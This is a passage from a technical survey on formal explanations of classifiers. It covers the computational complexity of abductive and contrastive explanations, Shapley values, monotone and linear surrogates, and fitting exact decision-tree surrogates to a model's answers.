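Finding one abductive explanation is easy in all three families, but answering some closely related questions is not. The table assumes yes-or-no features and two classes.

| Task | Tree | Free diagram | d-DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abductive explanation | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Smallest abductive explanation | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Smallest contrastive explanation | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
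| All contrastive explanations | polynomial | can be exponentially many | can be exponentially many |
| All abductive explanations | can be exponentially many | can be exponentially many | can be exponentially many |

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard even for trees. A short proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding a smallest hitting set for given sets I₁, …, Iᵣ.

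The construction is a tree with a feature for every element and r extra features s₁, …, sᵣ. The tree tests s₁, …, sᵣ in order and outputs 1 if all of them are 1. At the first sⱼ that is 0, it switches to testing the features in Iⱼ. It then outputs 1 as soon as one of those is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0.

Suppose the input to be explained has every feature equal to 1. The tree has one leaf of class 0 for each j, and the list for that leaf is Iⱼ together with sⱼ. An abductive explanation must include a feature from each list. A smallest one never needs to include sⱼ, because any element of Iⱼ could replace it and might cover other lists as well. A smallest abductive explanation therefore has the same size as a smallest hitting set, so a fast algorithm for finding smallest abductive explanations would also solve the hitting set problem.

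The same tree can have exponentially many abductive explanations, just as a dataset can. If r = 20 and each set Iⱼ contains one element, different for each j, the tree has 40 tests and 1,048,576 abductive explanations, but only 20 contrastive ones.

If the analyst only wants to know whether there is an explanation with at most k features, trying every set of up to k features takes roughly nᵏ tests, which is practical for k = 2 or 3. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard when k is the parameter, so it is unlikely that any algorithm could keep k out of the exponent of n.

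Smallest contrastive explanations are easier to find. For trees and free diagrams, an algorithm can work up from the leaves, calculating at each test the fewest changes to v needed to reach another class. For a d-DNNF, it can count the inputs of each class that differ from v in exactly one feature, then in two, and so on, until it finds some in another class.

Unlike a tree, a decision diagram can have far more contrastive explanations for an input than it has tests, because many paths can lead to the same leaf. In the model that requires at least ten ones among 20 features, an all-ones input changes class when any eleven features become 0. The diagram with 110 tests therefore has 167,960 contrastive explanations for that input.

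An auditor may want to know whether a sensitive feature, such as nationality, appears in any explanation of a decision. For a tree, the auditor can list all the contrastive explanations and check whether any of them contains the feature. The answer is the same for abductive explanations, since the same features occur in both kinds. For decision diagrams, Huang and colleagues prove only that the problem is in NP, meaning that a "yes" answer has a short proof.

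Listing explanations can be practical despite the worst cases. In experiments with circuits, Huang and colleagues trained trees on eleven datasets and converted them to d-DNNFs. Listing every abductive and contrastive explanation of an input always took less than 0.2 seconds. The circuits were small, though, with at most 484 nodes, and no input had more than 36 abductive explanations.

Counting also helps in the search for probabilistic explanations, which make the class highly likely instead of certain. Izza and colleagues show that, for a d-DNNF, a set from which no single feature can be dropped can be found in polynomial time. Such a set may not be minimal, because dropping two features may work even when dropping either one does not. This can happen because fixing an additional feature can lower the probability. For applicant f, a steady income alone gives a 75 per cent chance of approval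 if the other features are random, but adding "no savings" reduces it to 50 per cent. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a minimal probabilistic explanation can be hard even for trees.

### Exact Shapley values

Some users want a score for each feature instead of a set of features. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common choice. Let e(S) be the average output of σ when the features in S have their values from v and the others vary at random. Fixing the features one by one moves this average from e(∅), where nothing is fixed, to σ(v). The Shapley value of feature i is the change that occurs when i is fixed, averaged over all possible orders:

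φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i.

For applicant h, with all eight inputs equally likely, the average rises by 5/8, from 3/8 to 1. Income adds 11/24, and savings and the guarantor add 1/12 each.

The sum has 2ⁿ⁻¹ terms, but the weight of each term depends only on the size of S. It is therefore enough to know the total of e(S) over all sets of each size. If the features vary independently, a d-DNNF gives these totals in polynomial time. The method is the same as for counting, but with polynomials in a variable z instead of numbers:

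- A feature or negation that is true with probability p gets p + z if it is true in v, and p if it is not.
- An AND gate multiplies the polynomials of its inputs.
- An OR gate adds them, after multiplying each one by (1 + z) for every feature that it lacks and another input has.

The coefficient of zᵏ in the result is the total of e(S) over all sets of k features. To score income for applicant h, first fix x₁ = 1. The rest of the circuit gives

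(½ + z)(1 + z) + ½(½ + z) = ¾ + 2z + z².

The average is ¾ with income alone, totals 2 across the two sets that add one more feature, and is 1 for the set with everything. If income is random instead, all three numbers are halved, so the differences are 3/8, 1 and ½. Weighting these by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and adding them gives 11/24.

Trees and free diagrams with yes-or-no features also allow exact Shapley values, since they are easy to rewrite as d-DNNFs. The features can have different probabilities, such as their frequencies in the dataset, but they must be independent. If they are correlated, as income and savings usually are, multiplying at AND gates gives the wrong average.

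If a family allows fast computation of exact Shapley values when all inputs are equally likely, it must also allow fast counting of the inputs with class 1. This is because the Shapley values add up to σ(v) − e(∅), and under that distribution e(∅) determines how many inputs have class 1. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* proves that counting is intractable even for perceptrons, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false.

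### How large the surrogate has to be

Polynomial time means polynomial in the size of the surrogate, so a fast algorithm is little help if the surrogate is enormous. With yes-or-no features, every tree is also a free diagram, and every free diagram can become a d-DNNF of about the same size. Each test on feature i turns into

(xᵢ AND the "yes" branch) OR (¬xᵢ AND the "no" branch).

The OR gate is deterministic because its two inputs require different values of xᵢ. The AND gates are decomposable because no later test uses feature i.

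Converting a decision diagram into a tree can make it much larger. The model that outputs 1 when at least ten of its 20 features are 1 has a diagram with 110 tests. The all-ones input has 167,960 contrastive explanations, and each needs its own leaf that outputs 0, so any tree for this model has at least 167,960 such leaves.

The size of an ordered diagram can depend heavily on the order in which it tests the features. Suppose a model has 20 pairs of binary features and outputs 1 if both features in at least one pair are 1. A diagram that tests the pairs one after another needs 40 test nodes. If it instead tests the first feature of every pair before any second feature, it has to distinguish all 1,048,576 combinations of the first features' values. A free diagram can use different orders on different branches, but doesn't have to, so the smallest free diagram is never larger than the smallest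 ordered one.

In the experiments with circuits, Huang and colleagues also converted the trees into sentential decision diagrams, a more structured kind of d-DNNF, and used software to make them smaller. This reduced the circuit from 484 nodes to 96 on a dataset based on parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), but on one text dataset the circuit went from 14 nodes to 15.

Despite these differences, a tree can always fit a dataset of m rows with at most m − 1 tests. Size becomes a serious obstacle when the surrogate must agree with the model on every possible input, as when people compile a model exactly into a circuit.

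## Choosing a family that fits only some datasets: monotone, linear and restricted logical classifiers

Trees, decision diagrams and d-DNNF circuits can copy any labelling of the rows. Some other families that are easy to explain cannot, so an analyst has to check whether they can match a particular dataset. This is often worth doing, because the classes a tree assigns to inputs outside the dataset depend on which tests the fitting program happened to pick. If the analyst knows that the bank's model never penalises an applicant for having savings, a surrogate with the same property avoids some mistakes on those inputs. A smallest abductive explanation is also easy to find for a linear classifier, but NP-hard to find for a tree.

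### Monotone classifiers

A classifier is *monotone* if raising the value of a feature never lowers the class. The definition requires an order on each feature's values and on the classes. The bank's model is monotone, because gaining an income, savings or a guarantor can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse. If a feature such as debt counts against applicants, the analyst can reverse its scale.

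Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, use this property to check a set of features with only two calls to the classifier, one for each of two completions. Both completions keep the features in the set at their values in v. The lowest completion sets all the other features to their lowest values, and the highest completion sets them to their highest values. Every matching input lies between these two, so its class lies between theirs. If both completions have the same class, the set guarantees that class. If their classes differ, at least one completion is a counterexample.

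The deletion algorithm therefore needs two calls per feature. Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier that grades students. The score is 0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, or the mark for an optional project if that is higher. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 9 earns an A. A student with marks of 10, 10, 5 and 0 scores 9.5. The algorithm tries to free one feature at a time:

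| Feature | Lowest completion | Grade | Highest completion | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | (0, 10, 5, 0) | C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Exam | (10, 0, 5, 0) | E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | A | keep |
| Homework | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | A | free |
| Project | (10, 10, 0, 0) | A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | A | free |

The explanation is that the student got 10 in both the quiz and the exam. To find a contrastive explanation, the algorithm starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, as long as the two completions still have different classes. For this student, it returns only the exam.

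None of this requires access to the classifier's inner workings. Confirming an explanation of an arbitrary black-box classifier can take exponentially many queries, but two are enough if the classifier is monotone. An analyst who can query a model and knows that it is monotone therefore needs no surrogate. The analyst has to know this from how the developers built the model, because queries could miss a single exception anywhere in the feature space. If the model is not monotone, a false explanation can pass the two-query test.

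Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their method with the sampling tool Anchors on two datasets. On bankruptcy-risk data, Anchors called the classifier 1,217 times on average and their method called it 24 times. On diabetes data, the averages were 2,967 and 16. The two methods' explanations were about equally long, but Anchors' explanations had counterexamples for 64.1 per cent of the inputs in the bankruptcy data and 18.8 per cent in the diabetes data.

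Other questions about monotone classifiers remain hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that deciding whether an input has more than n/2 abductive explanations is NP-complete. Finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard, because any smallest hitting set problem can be written this way. Given a collection of sets of features, the classifier that outputs 1 when the input has at least one 1 in every set is monotone, and a smallest explanation of the all-ones input is a smallest hitting set of the collection.

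### Fitting a monotone surrogate

An analyst who has only a dataset can find a monotone surrogate that matches every row if and only if no row is at or below another in every feature but has a higher class. Such a pair rules out a monotone fit. If there is no such pair, let σ(x) be the highest class among the rows at or below x in every feature, or the lowest class of all if there are no such rows. Raising a feature can only add rows to this comparison, so σ is monotone. It also matches the dataset, because each row is at or below itself and no row below it has a higher class. Comparing all pairs of rows takes O(m²n) time.

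For rows a, d, g and h of the loan example, this σ approves applicants with both an income and savings. Of the monotone surrogates that match these rows, it approves the fewest applicants. The one that approves the most refuses only inputs at or below a refused row, which here means everyone without an income. Every other monotone classifier that matches the rows approves everyone the first approves and refuses everyone the second refuses.

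If the model is known to be monotone, it also lies between them. It then approves everyone the cautious surrogate approves, so an explanation of an approval that holds for the cautious surrogate also holds for the model. For applicant h this gives "income and savings", a true explanation that the analyst gets from four rows and no queries. The generous surrogate gives "income" alone, which is false for applicant e. For refusals, the analyst should use the generous surrogate, because the model refuses everyone that surrogate refuses. It explains applicant a's refusal by "no income", which is also true of the model.

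### Linear and naive Bayes classifiers

A linear classifier with two classes assigns points to each feature value and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find a smallest abductive explanation in O(n log n) time.

Take four yes-or-no features and a classifier that outputs 1 when

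4a + 3b + 2c + d > 5.

The input (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 10, so its margin over the threshold is 5. Freeing a feature can lower the score by at most 4 for a, 3 for b, 2 for c and 1 for d. The class cannot change as long as the total possible drop stays below the margin. The algorithm frees the features with the smallest drops first. Freeing d and c gives a total drop of 3, which is below the margin, but freeing b as well would raise it to 6. The explanation is therefore {a = 1, b = 1}, and these two features alone score 7, which is above the threshold.

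In general, let s(v) be the margin and wᵢ(u) the points for value u of feature i. The cost of freeing feature i is

δᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ) − min over u of wᵢ(u),

and a set X guarantees class 1 exactly when the sum of δᵢ over all features outside X is less than s(v). For an input of class 0, δᵢ is the most by which the feature could raise the score, and the total cost may equal the distance to the threshold.

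The result is a smallest explanation because the algorithm frees features in order of how much each can lower the score, smallest first. The first k features in this order can together lower the score no more than any other k features, so if any k features can be freed, these can. An algorithm that started with a would free it, which can lower the score by 4, and could then free nothing else. It would return {b, c, d}, which is an abductive explanation but not a smallest one.

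The same algorithm works for *naive Bayes* classifiers, which estimate how probable each class is on the assumption that the features are independent within a class. Such a classifier picks the class c with the largest product Pr(c) · Pr(x₁|c) · … · Pr(xₙ|c). With two classes, taking logarithms turns the comparison of products into a comparison of sums:

log [Pr(1) / Pr(0)] + Σ log [Pr(xᵢ|1) / Pr(xᵢ|0)] > 0.

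This is a linear classifier in which each feature value earns the logarithm of a ratio.

Marques-Silva and colleagues describe a classifier that predicts whether a radio listener is young or old from which of four stations they like. It classifies a listener who likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4 as young, with a margin of 2.53. Liking station 3 is evidence of being old, so letting that feature vary cannot reduce the margin. Letting station 4 vary can reduce it by up to 2.48, which still leaves it positive. Varying station 1 or 2 could reduce it by far more, so both must stay fixed, and the explanation is "likes station 1 and does not like station 2".

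They also list all abductive explanations of an input, taking O(n log n) time between consecutive explanations. On naive Bayes classifiers for 37 datasets, listing up to a million explanations of an input took at most 12 seconds. An older method, which first compiles each classifier into a circuit, could compile the classifiers for only nine of the datasets within two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory.

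Izza and colleagues give a method for finding probabilistic explanations of naive Bayes classifiers. It takes pseudo-polynomial time, so it is fast when the points are small whole numbers. As with d-DNNFs, the method finds a set of features from which no single feature can be dropped.

The greedy algorithm depends on having a single threshold. With three or more classes, the predicted class has a separate margin over each other class, and freeing a feature may reduce one margin slightly and another a lot. The features then have no single order from smallest to largest reduction, so the greedy rule of freeing those with the smallest reduction first no longer makes sense. The deletion algorithm still finds an abductive explanation by checking the margin over every other class.

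Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, study a related case, linear classifiers that decline to answer when the score falls between two thresholds. For an input that gets an answer, the greedy algorithm still finds a smallest explanation. For a rejected input, the explanation must keep the score between the two thresholds, and they find it with integer programming, which is NP-hard in general but was fast in their tests on ten datasets. The slowest dataset was images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, where explaining a rejected input took 0.17 seconds on average, compared with five minutes for Anchors.

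### When a linear surrogate fits

A linear surrogate can match a two-class dataset if and only if the dataset is *linearly separable*, meaning that some choice of weights and threshold puts every row on the correct side. Linear programming can check for separability in polynomial time. The constraints require every row of class 1 to score at least 1 and every row of class 0 to score at most −1, with the threshold at 0. Features with more than two values need a separate yes-or-no column for each value.

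The standard example of a dataset that no linear classifier matches is XOR, where the class is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. Suppose a linear classifier with constant w₀ and weights w₁ and w₂ matched all four rows. The two rows of class 1 require w₀ + w₁ > 0 and w₀ + w₂ > 0, so 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0. The two rows of class 0 require w₀ ≤ 0 and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, so 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0, which is a contradiction.

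The bank's model approves an applicant when 2 × income + savings + guarantor exceeds 2. This rule is linear, so every dataset it labels is separable. Small datasets with many features are often separable whatever the model is. If no row is a weighted average of the others, even with negative weights allowed, every labelling of the rows is separable. This can happen only when m ≤ n + 1.

Two-class naive Bayes classifiers can fit exactly the same datasets. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) presents several classic results on the limits of what they can express. In practice, though, people set the classifier's probabilities by counting how often each value occurs in each class, which can misclassify rows even when the dataset is separable. An analyst who wants an exact fit should solve for the points directly.

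### Horn, 2-CNF and affine formulas

A logical formula can also serve as a surrogate for yes-or-no features. Suppose the formula is a list of conditions, and the surrogate outputs 1 when the input meets all of them. Three restricted languages allow fast explanations:

- *Horn*: each condition has the form "if these features are all 1, then that feature is 1" or "these features are not all 1".
- *2-CNF*: each condition requires at least one of two feature values, such as "savings or a guarantor".
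- *Affine*: each condition states whether the number of ones among certain features is odd or even.

A set of fixed values guarantees class 1 if it satisfies every condition whatever the other features are, which is easy to check one condition at a time. It guarantees class 0 if no choice of the free features satisfies all the conditions together. Checking this is a satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete for general formulas but takes polynomial time in these three languages. For affine formulas, it amounts to solving linear equations modulo 2. The deletion algorithm therefore finds an abductive explanation in polynomial time for either class.

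However, affine surrogates can give long explanations. If one feature in a condition is unknown, the number of ones could be odd or even, so an explanation of class 1 must include every feature that occurs in any condition.

Each language has its own test for an exact fit. They all compare each row z of class 0 with the rows of class 1:

- A Horn formula fits unless some z is the *intersection* of rows of class 1, meaning that z has a 1 exactly where all of those rows do. To test this, take every row of class 1 that has a 1 wherever z does, and intersect them.
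- A 2-CNF formula fits if every z has a pair of feature values that no row of class 1 has. The formula then forbids that pair.
- An affine formula fits unless some z is the sum of an odd number of rows of class 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination can test this.

In the loan example, applicant e is refused but is the intersection of f and g, who are both approved. A Horn formula for approvals therefore cannot fit a dataset that contains all three. Refusals can be described by the Horn formula "income and savings are not both present" and "income and a guarantor are not both present", so both classes are worth trying before ruling out Horn formulas. The model can also be written as the 2-CNF formula "income" and "savings or a guarantor".

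Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard for Horn, 2-CNF and affine formulas. For Horn and 2-CNF, take any graph, make each vertex a feature, and require that the two features joined by an edge are not both 1. The all-zeros input has class 1, and an explanation must include at least one end of every edge. A smallest explanation is therefore a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find. For affine formulas, explaining class 0 includes, as a special case, finding the codeword closest to a garbled message, which is also NP-hard.

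### Trees that test several features at once

These languages are more useful as the tests in a decision tree. An ordinary tree tests one feature at a time, so it needs 2²⁰ leaves to compute whether 20 features contain an odd number of ones. If a test can check the parity of any set of features, one test is enough. Such a tree can also test single features, so it can fit any dataset.

To explain a decision, the algorithm goes through the leaves of other classes and checks whether some input can meet every condition on the path to each leaf while keeping the fixed values. This check takes polynomial time if the tests and their negations belong to a language in which satisfiability is easy to decide. Parity tests qualify because the negation of "odd" is "even". Clauses from Horn and 2-CNF formulas also qualify, because a false clause fixes the value of every feature in it.

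If a decision tree tests weighted sums of features that can take any real value in a range, linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether a path is possible. If the features are yes-or-no, the same question is an integer programming problem and NP-hard in general. A single linear classifier avoids this difficulty because it has only one inequality to check, while a path can contain many. Carbonnel, Cooper and Marques-Silva prove in *Tractable Explaining of Multivariate Decision Trees* (2023) that, for every language of tests on yes-or-no features, finding an abductive explanation is either possible in polynomial time or NP-hard.

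### When no exact fit exists

The question of which families can fit a dataset is older than formal explainability. In *Cause-Effect Relationships and Partially Defined Boolean Functions*, Crama, Hammer and Ibaraki (1988) sought to derive concise theories of what causes an effect from limited observations. *Bidual Horn functions and extensions* (Ibaraki, Eiter and Makino, 1999) defines a *partially defined Boolean function* as two disjoint sets of inputs, one labelled true and the other false. A dataset with two classes and yes-or-no features is therefore a partially defined Boolean function. An *extension* is a classifier on the whole feature space that agrees with the dataset, so an exact fit is an extension that belongs to the chosen family.

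If the family contains no extension, the analyst can look for the classifier in it that is wrong on the fewest rows. *Error-free and best-fit extensions of partially defined Boolean functions* (Boros, Ibaraki and Makino, 1998) calls this a best-fit extension. How hard it is to find depends on the family. *Monotone Extensions of Boolean Data Sets* (Boros et al., 1997) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for monotone classifiers.

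A conflict is a pair of rows in which the class 1 row is at or below the class 0 row. A monotone classifier must get at least one row of each conflict wrong. If we remove a set of rows that includes at least one from each conflict, a monotone classifier can fit the rest. The fewest possible errors is therefore the size of a smallest such set. The monotone case is easy because every conflict joins a row of class 1 to a row of class 0, so standard matching algorithms find a smallest set quickly. For instance, if a model approves e but refuses f and g, and the only conflicts are between e and f and between e and g, the best monotone surrogate is wrong only about e.

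Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset is NP-hard, although checking whether one with no errors exists is easy. Standard training methods minimise some other penalty and may leave more errors than necessary.

A surrogate cannot explain the model's decision on an input where the two disagree. Suppose the model is XOR and the surrogate outputs 1 when at least one of the two features is 1. They disagree only on (1, 1). For that input, "feature 1 = 1" is a reason for the surrogate's output of 1, but the model outputs 0.

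The error also affects explanations of inputs that the surrogate classifies correctly. The surrogate's explanation for the class of (1, 0) is also "feature 1 = 1", but (1, 1) matches this explanation and has the other class. Validity, the requirement that no row contradicts an explanation, therefore fails. Coherence still holds if the analyst explains only rows that the surrogate classifies correctly, because its proof requires only that the surrogate agree with the model on the two rows being explained.

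If the surrogate makes only a few errors, the analyst can repair it. With r misclassified rows, a tree with at most rn tests can give each of these rows its own leaf with the correct class. The original linear or monotone classifier decides at every other leaf. Each leaf fixes the values of some features, so the usual test for the original classifier still works there, and checking all the leaves takes polynomial time. In the XOR example, the repaired surrogate explains (1, 0) by both features. The explanation of a repaired row may need nearly every feature, since its neighbours tend to belong to the other class.

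Another option is to let the surrogate abstain. Fernandes and Rocha suggest that a linear surrogate with a reject option could mark the regions where it is unreliable, but they leave this for future work. The surrogate would abstain on rows that score between two thresholds. If the thresholds are far enough apart, no row gets a wrong class, but the explanation for the rows in between covers only why the surrogate abstained, not why the model made its decision.

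### Families that are hard to explain

Decision lists, decision sets, random forests, boosted trees and neural networks are hard to explain in general. A *decision set* is an unordered collection of rules that all assign the same class, and inputs that match no rule get the other class. Checking whether such a set outputs the same class for every input amounts to checking whether a logical formula is always true. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding one abductive explanation for a decision set or list is co-NP-hard even if each rule tests only a fixed number of features. A single rule is not necessarily the reason for a decision that many rules could affect, even though people often recommend such rules because they are easy to read.

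Boosted trees are hard because they take a weighted vote among trees, which includes the equal vote of a random forest as a special case.

Ordyniak and colleagues also ask which restrictions make these families easier. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* in a quantity k if an algorithm can solve it in time equal to some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the input size. The function may grow very fast, but the power does not depend on k. A weaker result is an algorithm whose running time is polynomial for each k, but with an exponent that increases with k.

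Random forests with few trees have an algorithm of the weaker kind. It attaches a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. It then labels each final leaf with the majority class of the leaves along its path. The resulting single tree always agrees with the forest, so the algorithms for trees apply. Three trees with 50 leaves each produce at most 125,000 leaves, which is manageable, but ten such trees could produce almost 98 quadrillion. Ordyniak and colleagues show that no algorithm is likely to keep the number of trees out of the exponent of the running time.

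Finding explanations, even smallest ones, is fixed-parameter tractable if both the number of trees and the size of each tree are small. The same is true of decision lists and sets if the number of rules is small, however many features each rule tests. Ordyniak and colleagues derive these results by translating the classifiers into circuits whose wiring is close to a tree.

Small contrastive explanations are easier to find. With n yes-or-no features, an analyst can search any classifier, including a neural network, by flipping every set of up to k features and querying the classifier each time. This takes roughly nᵏ queries. With 100 features and k = 2, the search takes 5,050 queries and either finds a smallest contrastive explanation or shows that none has two features or fewer. Ordyniak and colleagues give a faster algorithm for decision lists. If each rule tests at most t features, the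 algorithm's running time is proportional to tᵏ times the square of the list's size.

Solvers can explain many classifiers from the hard families in practice, but explaining a surrogate from one of these families would not be guaranteed to take polynomial time. The table compares the families for datasets with two classes and for abductive explanations.

| Family | An exact fit exists when | One explanation | Smallest explanation |
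|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | no row is at or below another and has a higher class | 2n classifier calls | NP-hard |
| Linear, naive Bayes | the classes are linearly separable | O(n log n) | O(n log n) |
| Horn formula | no row of class 0 is an intersection of rows of class 1 | polynomial | NP-hard |
| 2-CNF formula | every row of class 0 has a pair of values that no row of class 1 has | polynomial | NP-hard |
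| Affine formula | no row of class 0 is a sum of an odd number of rows of class 1 | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Tree with parity tests | always | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Random forest with a fixed number of trees | always, if the trees can be large enough | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Decision list or set, unrestricted forest, boosted trees, neural network | always, if the classifier can be large enough | co-NP-hard | at least as hard as finding one |

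## Fitting a surrogate to the model's answers

A single decision tree can match any dataset and is easy to explain, so it is a natural first choice for an analyst who knows nothing special about the model. To fit one, the analyst chooses a set of inputs, records the model's answer to each, divides numerical features into bands, deals with any rows that this makes identical, and then grows a tree until it agrees with the model on every row.

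### Preparing the rows

Amgoud and colleagues allow inputs from any source, including the model's training data, recent cases, or invented inputs that the analyst submits as queries. The dataset must contain every input whose decision needs an explanation, because the surrogate is only certain to agree with the model on inputs in the dataset. If the existing tree already gives the model's answer for a new applicant, the analyst can keep it. Otherwise the analyst has to change the tree, and the new one may give different reasons for earlier applicants' decisions.

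Each row's label is the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Suppose a bank's model approved someone who later defaulted. A tree trained on repayment records might predict a refusal for that person, and it would then explain a decision the bank never made.

Numerical features need thresholds. *Witty* (Staus, Komusiewicz and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest set of thresholds that separates all distinct values in the data, so rows that differ stay distinct. If the applicants' ages are 23, 31 and 58, two thresholds are enough. Wider bands, such as "aged 30 to 39", make explanations easier to read but can make different rows identical.

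If each threshold becomes its own yes-or-no feature, some explanations become redundant. Suppose a tree first approves everyone over 40 and then, among the rest, everyone over 30. For an applicant aged 45, "over 40" and "over 30" are both abductive explanations, but the first adds nothing, because everyone over 40 is also over 30. Cooper and Amgoud show that ignoring such dependencies can produce exponentially many superfluous explanations. They propose keeping an explanation only if no other one covers the same possible inputs and more, although this makes explanations much harder to compute. Treating age as one feature with three bands is simpler. The applicant's only explanation is then "over 40", which is true but narrower than "over 30".

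Suppose two applicants aged 31 and 39 are otherwise identical, and the model approves only one of them. If both fall into the band "30 to 39", no classifier that uses these bands can match both answers. Such conflicts are normal when the labels are true outcomes, since one of two identical borrowers may repay and the other default. But a deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input, so a conflict between its answers means the bands have merged inputs that differ. Adding a threshold between 31 and 39 resolves the conflict. An analyst who would rather keep the bands can use the model's more common answer, but then has no explanation for the rows where the model gave the other one.

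### Growing the tree

ID3, the algorithm from the zoo example, starts with all the rows at the top of the tree. If they all have the same label, it makes a leaf. Otherwise it picks the feature that best separates the classes, splits the rows by their values of that feature, and repeats the process on each part. It measures separation with entropy. If a share p of a group of rows has class 1 and the rest have class 0, the group's entropy is

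H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

which is 0 when all the rows have the same class and 1 when the classes are evenly split. A feature's *information gain* is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the parts, weighted by their numbers of rows.

Tree-fitting programs often prune branches to avoid fitting noise. The analyst has to switch this off, because the surrogate must match the model on every row. A program that stops when no feature has any gain would also fail. In the XOR dataset, splitting on either feature leaves one row of each class on both sides, so the gain is zero. The tree has to make that split anyway, and a second test on each side then separates the classes.

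For any m distinct rows, there is an exact tree with at most m − 1 tests. The proof is by induction on m. A single row needs one leaf and no tests. If there are more rows, at least two of them differ in some feature, so some test of the form "does feature i have value u?" sends m₁ rows one way and m₂ the other, where both numbers are at least 1 and add up to m. By the induction hypothesis, the two groups need at most m₁ − 1 and m₂ − 1 further tests. With the first test, the total is at most

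1 + (m₁ − 1) + (m₂ − 1) = m − 1.

This limit holds whenever each test separates some of the rows, so it also holds for ID3. Some datasets need all m − 1 tests. For example, a tree that tests one feature at a time needs a separate leaf for every row in the full table of a parity function.

Amgoud and colleagues give the running time of fitting as O(n²m) for n yes-or-no features and m rows. No path has to test a feature twice, so each row passes through at most n tests. At each test, the algorithm looks at the row's values for up to n features to calculate the gains. Each row therefore takes at most n² steps, which comes to at most 25 million steps for 10,000 rows and 50 features.

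### A worked example

For example, a model might have four yes-or-no features, a, b, c and d, and output 1 when (a and b) or (c and d) is true. The analyst does not know this rule and has only the model's answers to six inputs. With each input written in the order abcd, the model outputs 1 for 1100, 1111 and 0011, and 0 for 1010, 0101 and 0000.

For each feature, two of the three rows where it is 1 have class 1, as does one of the three rows where it is 0. All four features therefore have the same gain, 1 − H(1/3), or about 0.08. If ID3 breaks ties alphabetically, it tests feature a first. Among the rows with a = 1, b separates the classes perfectly, and among the rows with a = 0, c does. The resulting surrogate outputs the value of b when a is 1 and the value of c when a is 0.

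The tree's fidelity is 6/6 on the dataset and 13/16 on the feature space. It wrongly outputs 0 for 1011, and wrongly outputs 1 for 0010 and 0110. For the six rows, it gives eight abductive explanations:

| Row | Class | Explanation from the tree | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | yes |
| 1111 | 1 | a = 1, b = 1 | yes |
| 1111 | 1 | b = 1, c = 1 | no, because of 0110 |
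| 0011 | 1 | a = 0, c = 1 | no, because of 0010 and 0110 |
| 1010 | 0 | a = 1, b = 0 | no, because of 1011 |
| 0101 | 0 | a = 0, c = 0 | yes |
| 0000 | 0 | a = 0, c = 0 | yes |
| 0000 | 0 | b = 0, c = 0 | yes |

The tree agrees with the model on 81 per cent of the feature space, but only five of its eight explanations (63 per cent) are true of the model. Each explanation covers four inputs and is false if the tree disagrees with the model on any of them.

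The tree never tests d, so d appears in none of its explanations. Yet the model's only abductive explanation for row 0011 is "c = 1 and d = 1". If d were a sensitive feature such as nationality, an auditor who relied on this surrogate would wrongly conclude that it played no part.

### Looking for a smaller tree

An exact tree from ID3 can be much larger than necessary. The running time is still polynomial, since the tree has at most m − 1 tests. But an explanation never needs more features than there are tests on the path to the leaf, so a shallower tree lowers the maximum length of an explanation. Staus and colleagues add that people think small trees are more accurate on new data.

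Finding a smallest tree that matches every row is NP-hard, a result Staus and colleagues trace to Hyafil and Rivest in 1976. Being able to query the model does not remove the difficulty. In *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) prove that learning a smallest tree that approximates a function is NP-hard even if the learner can ask for the function's value on any input. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends this result to trees that only have to be close to the smallest size. However, the difficulty depends heavily on which inputs the tree has to be accurate on. Koch and colleagues point to an algorithm that takes almost polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely.

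According to Staus and colleagues, solvers can still find provably smallest trees for datasets of up to several hundred rows. Their solver starts with a single leaf and picks a row that the current tree gets wrong. It then tries every way of adding one test that moves this row to a new leaf with the right class. Each leaf has one row that must stay there, which rules out many tests. If the solver finds no exact tree with s tests, it tries s + 1. It solved 388 of 700 benchmark problems, while MurTree, the best of the earlier solvers they tested, solved 371.

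*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) surveys methods for fitting decision trees. Some solvers translate the whole problem into a mathematical program or a logical formula. Others solve each subtree separately and store the results to avoid solving the same subproblem twice. There are also compromises, such as SPLIT, which optimises the top levels of the tree and builds the rest with a greedy algorithm.

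Many solvers allow some errors in return for a smaller tree. Tu and Fan (2026), in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees*, minimise the error rate plus a penalty for each test. With the model's answers as labels, this becomes

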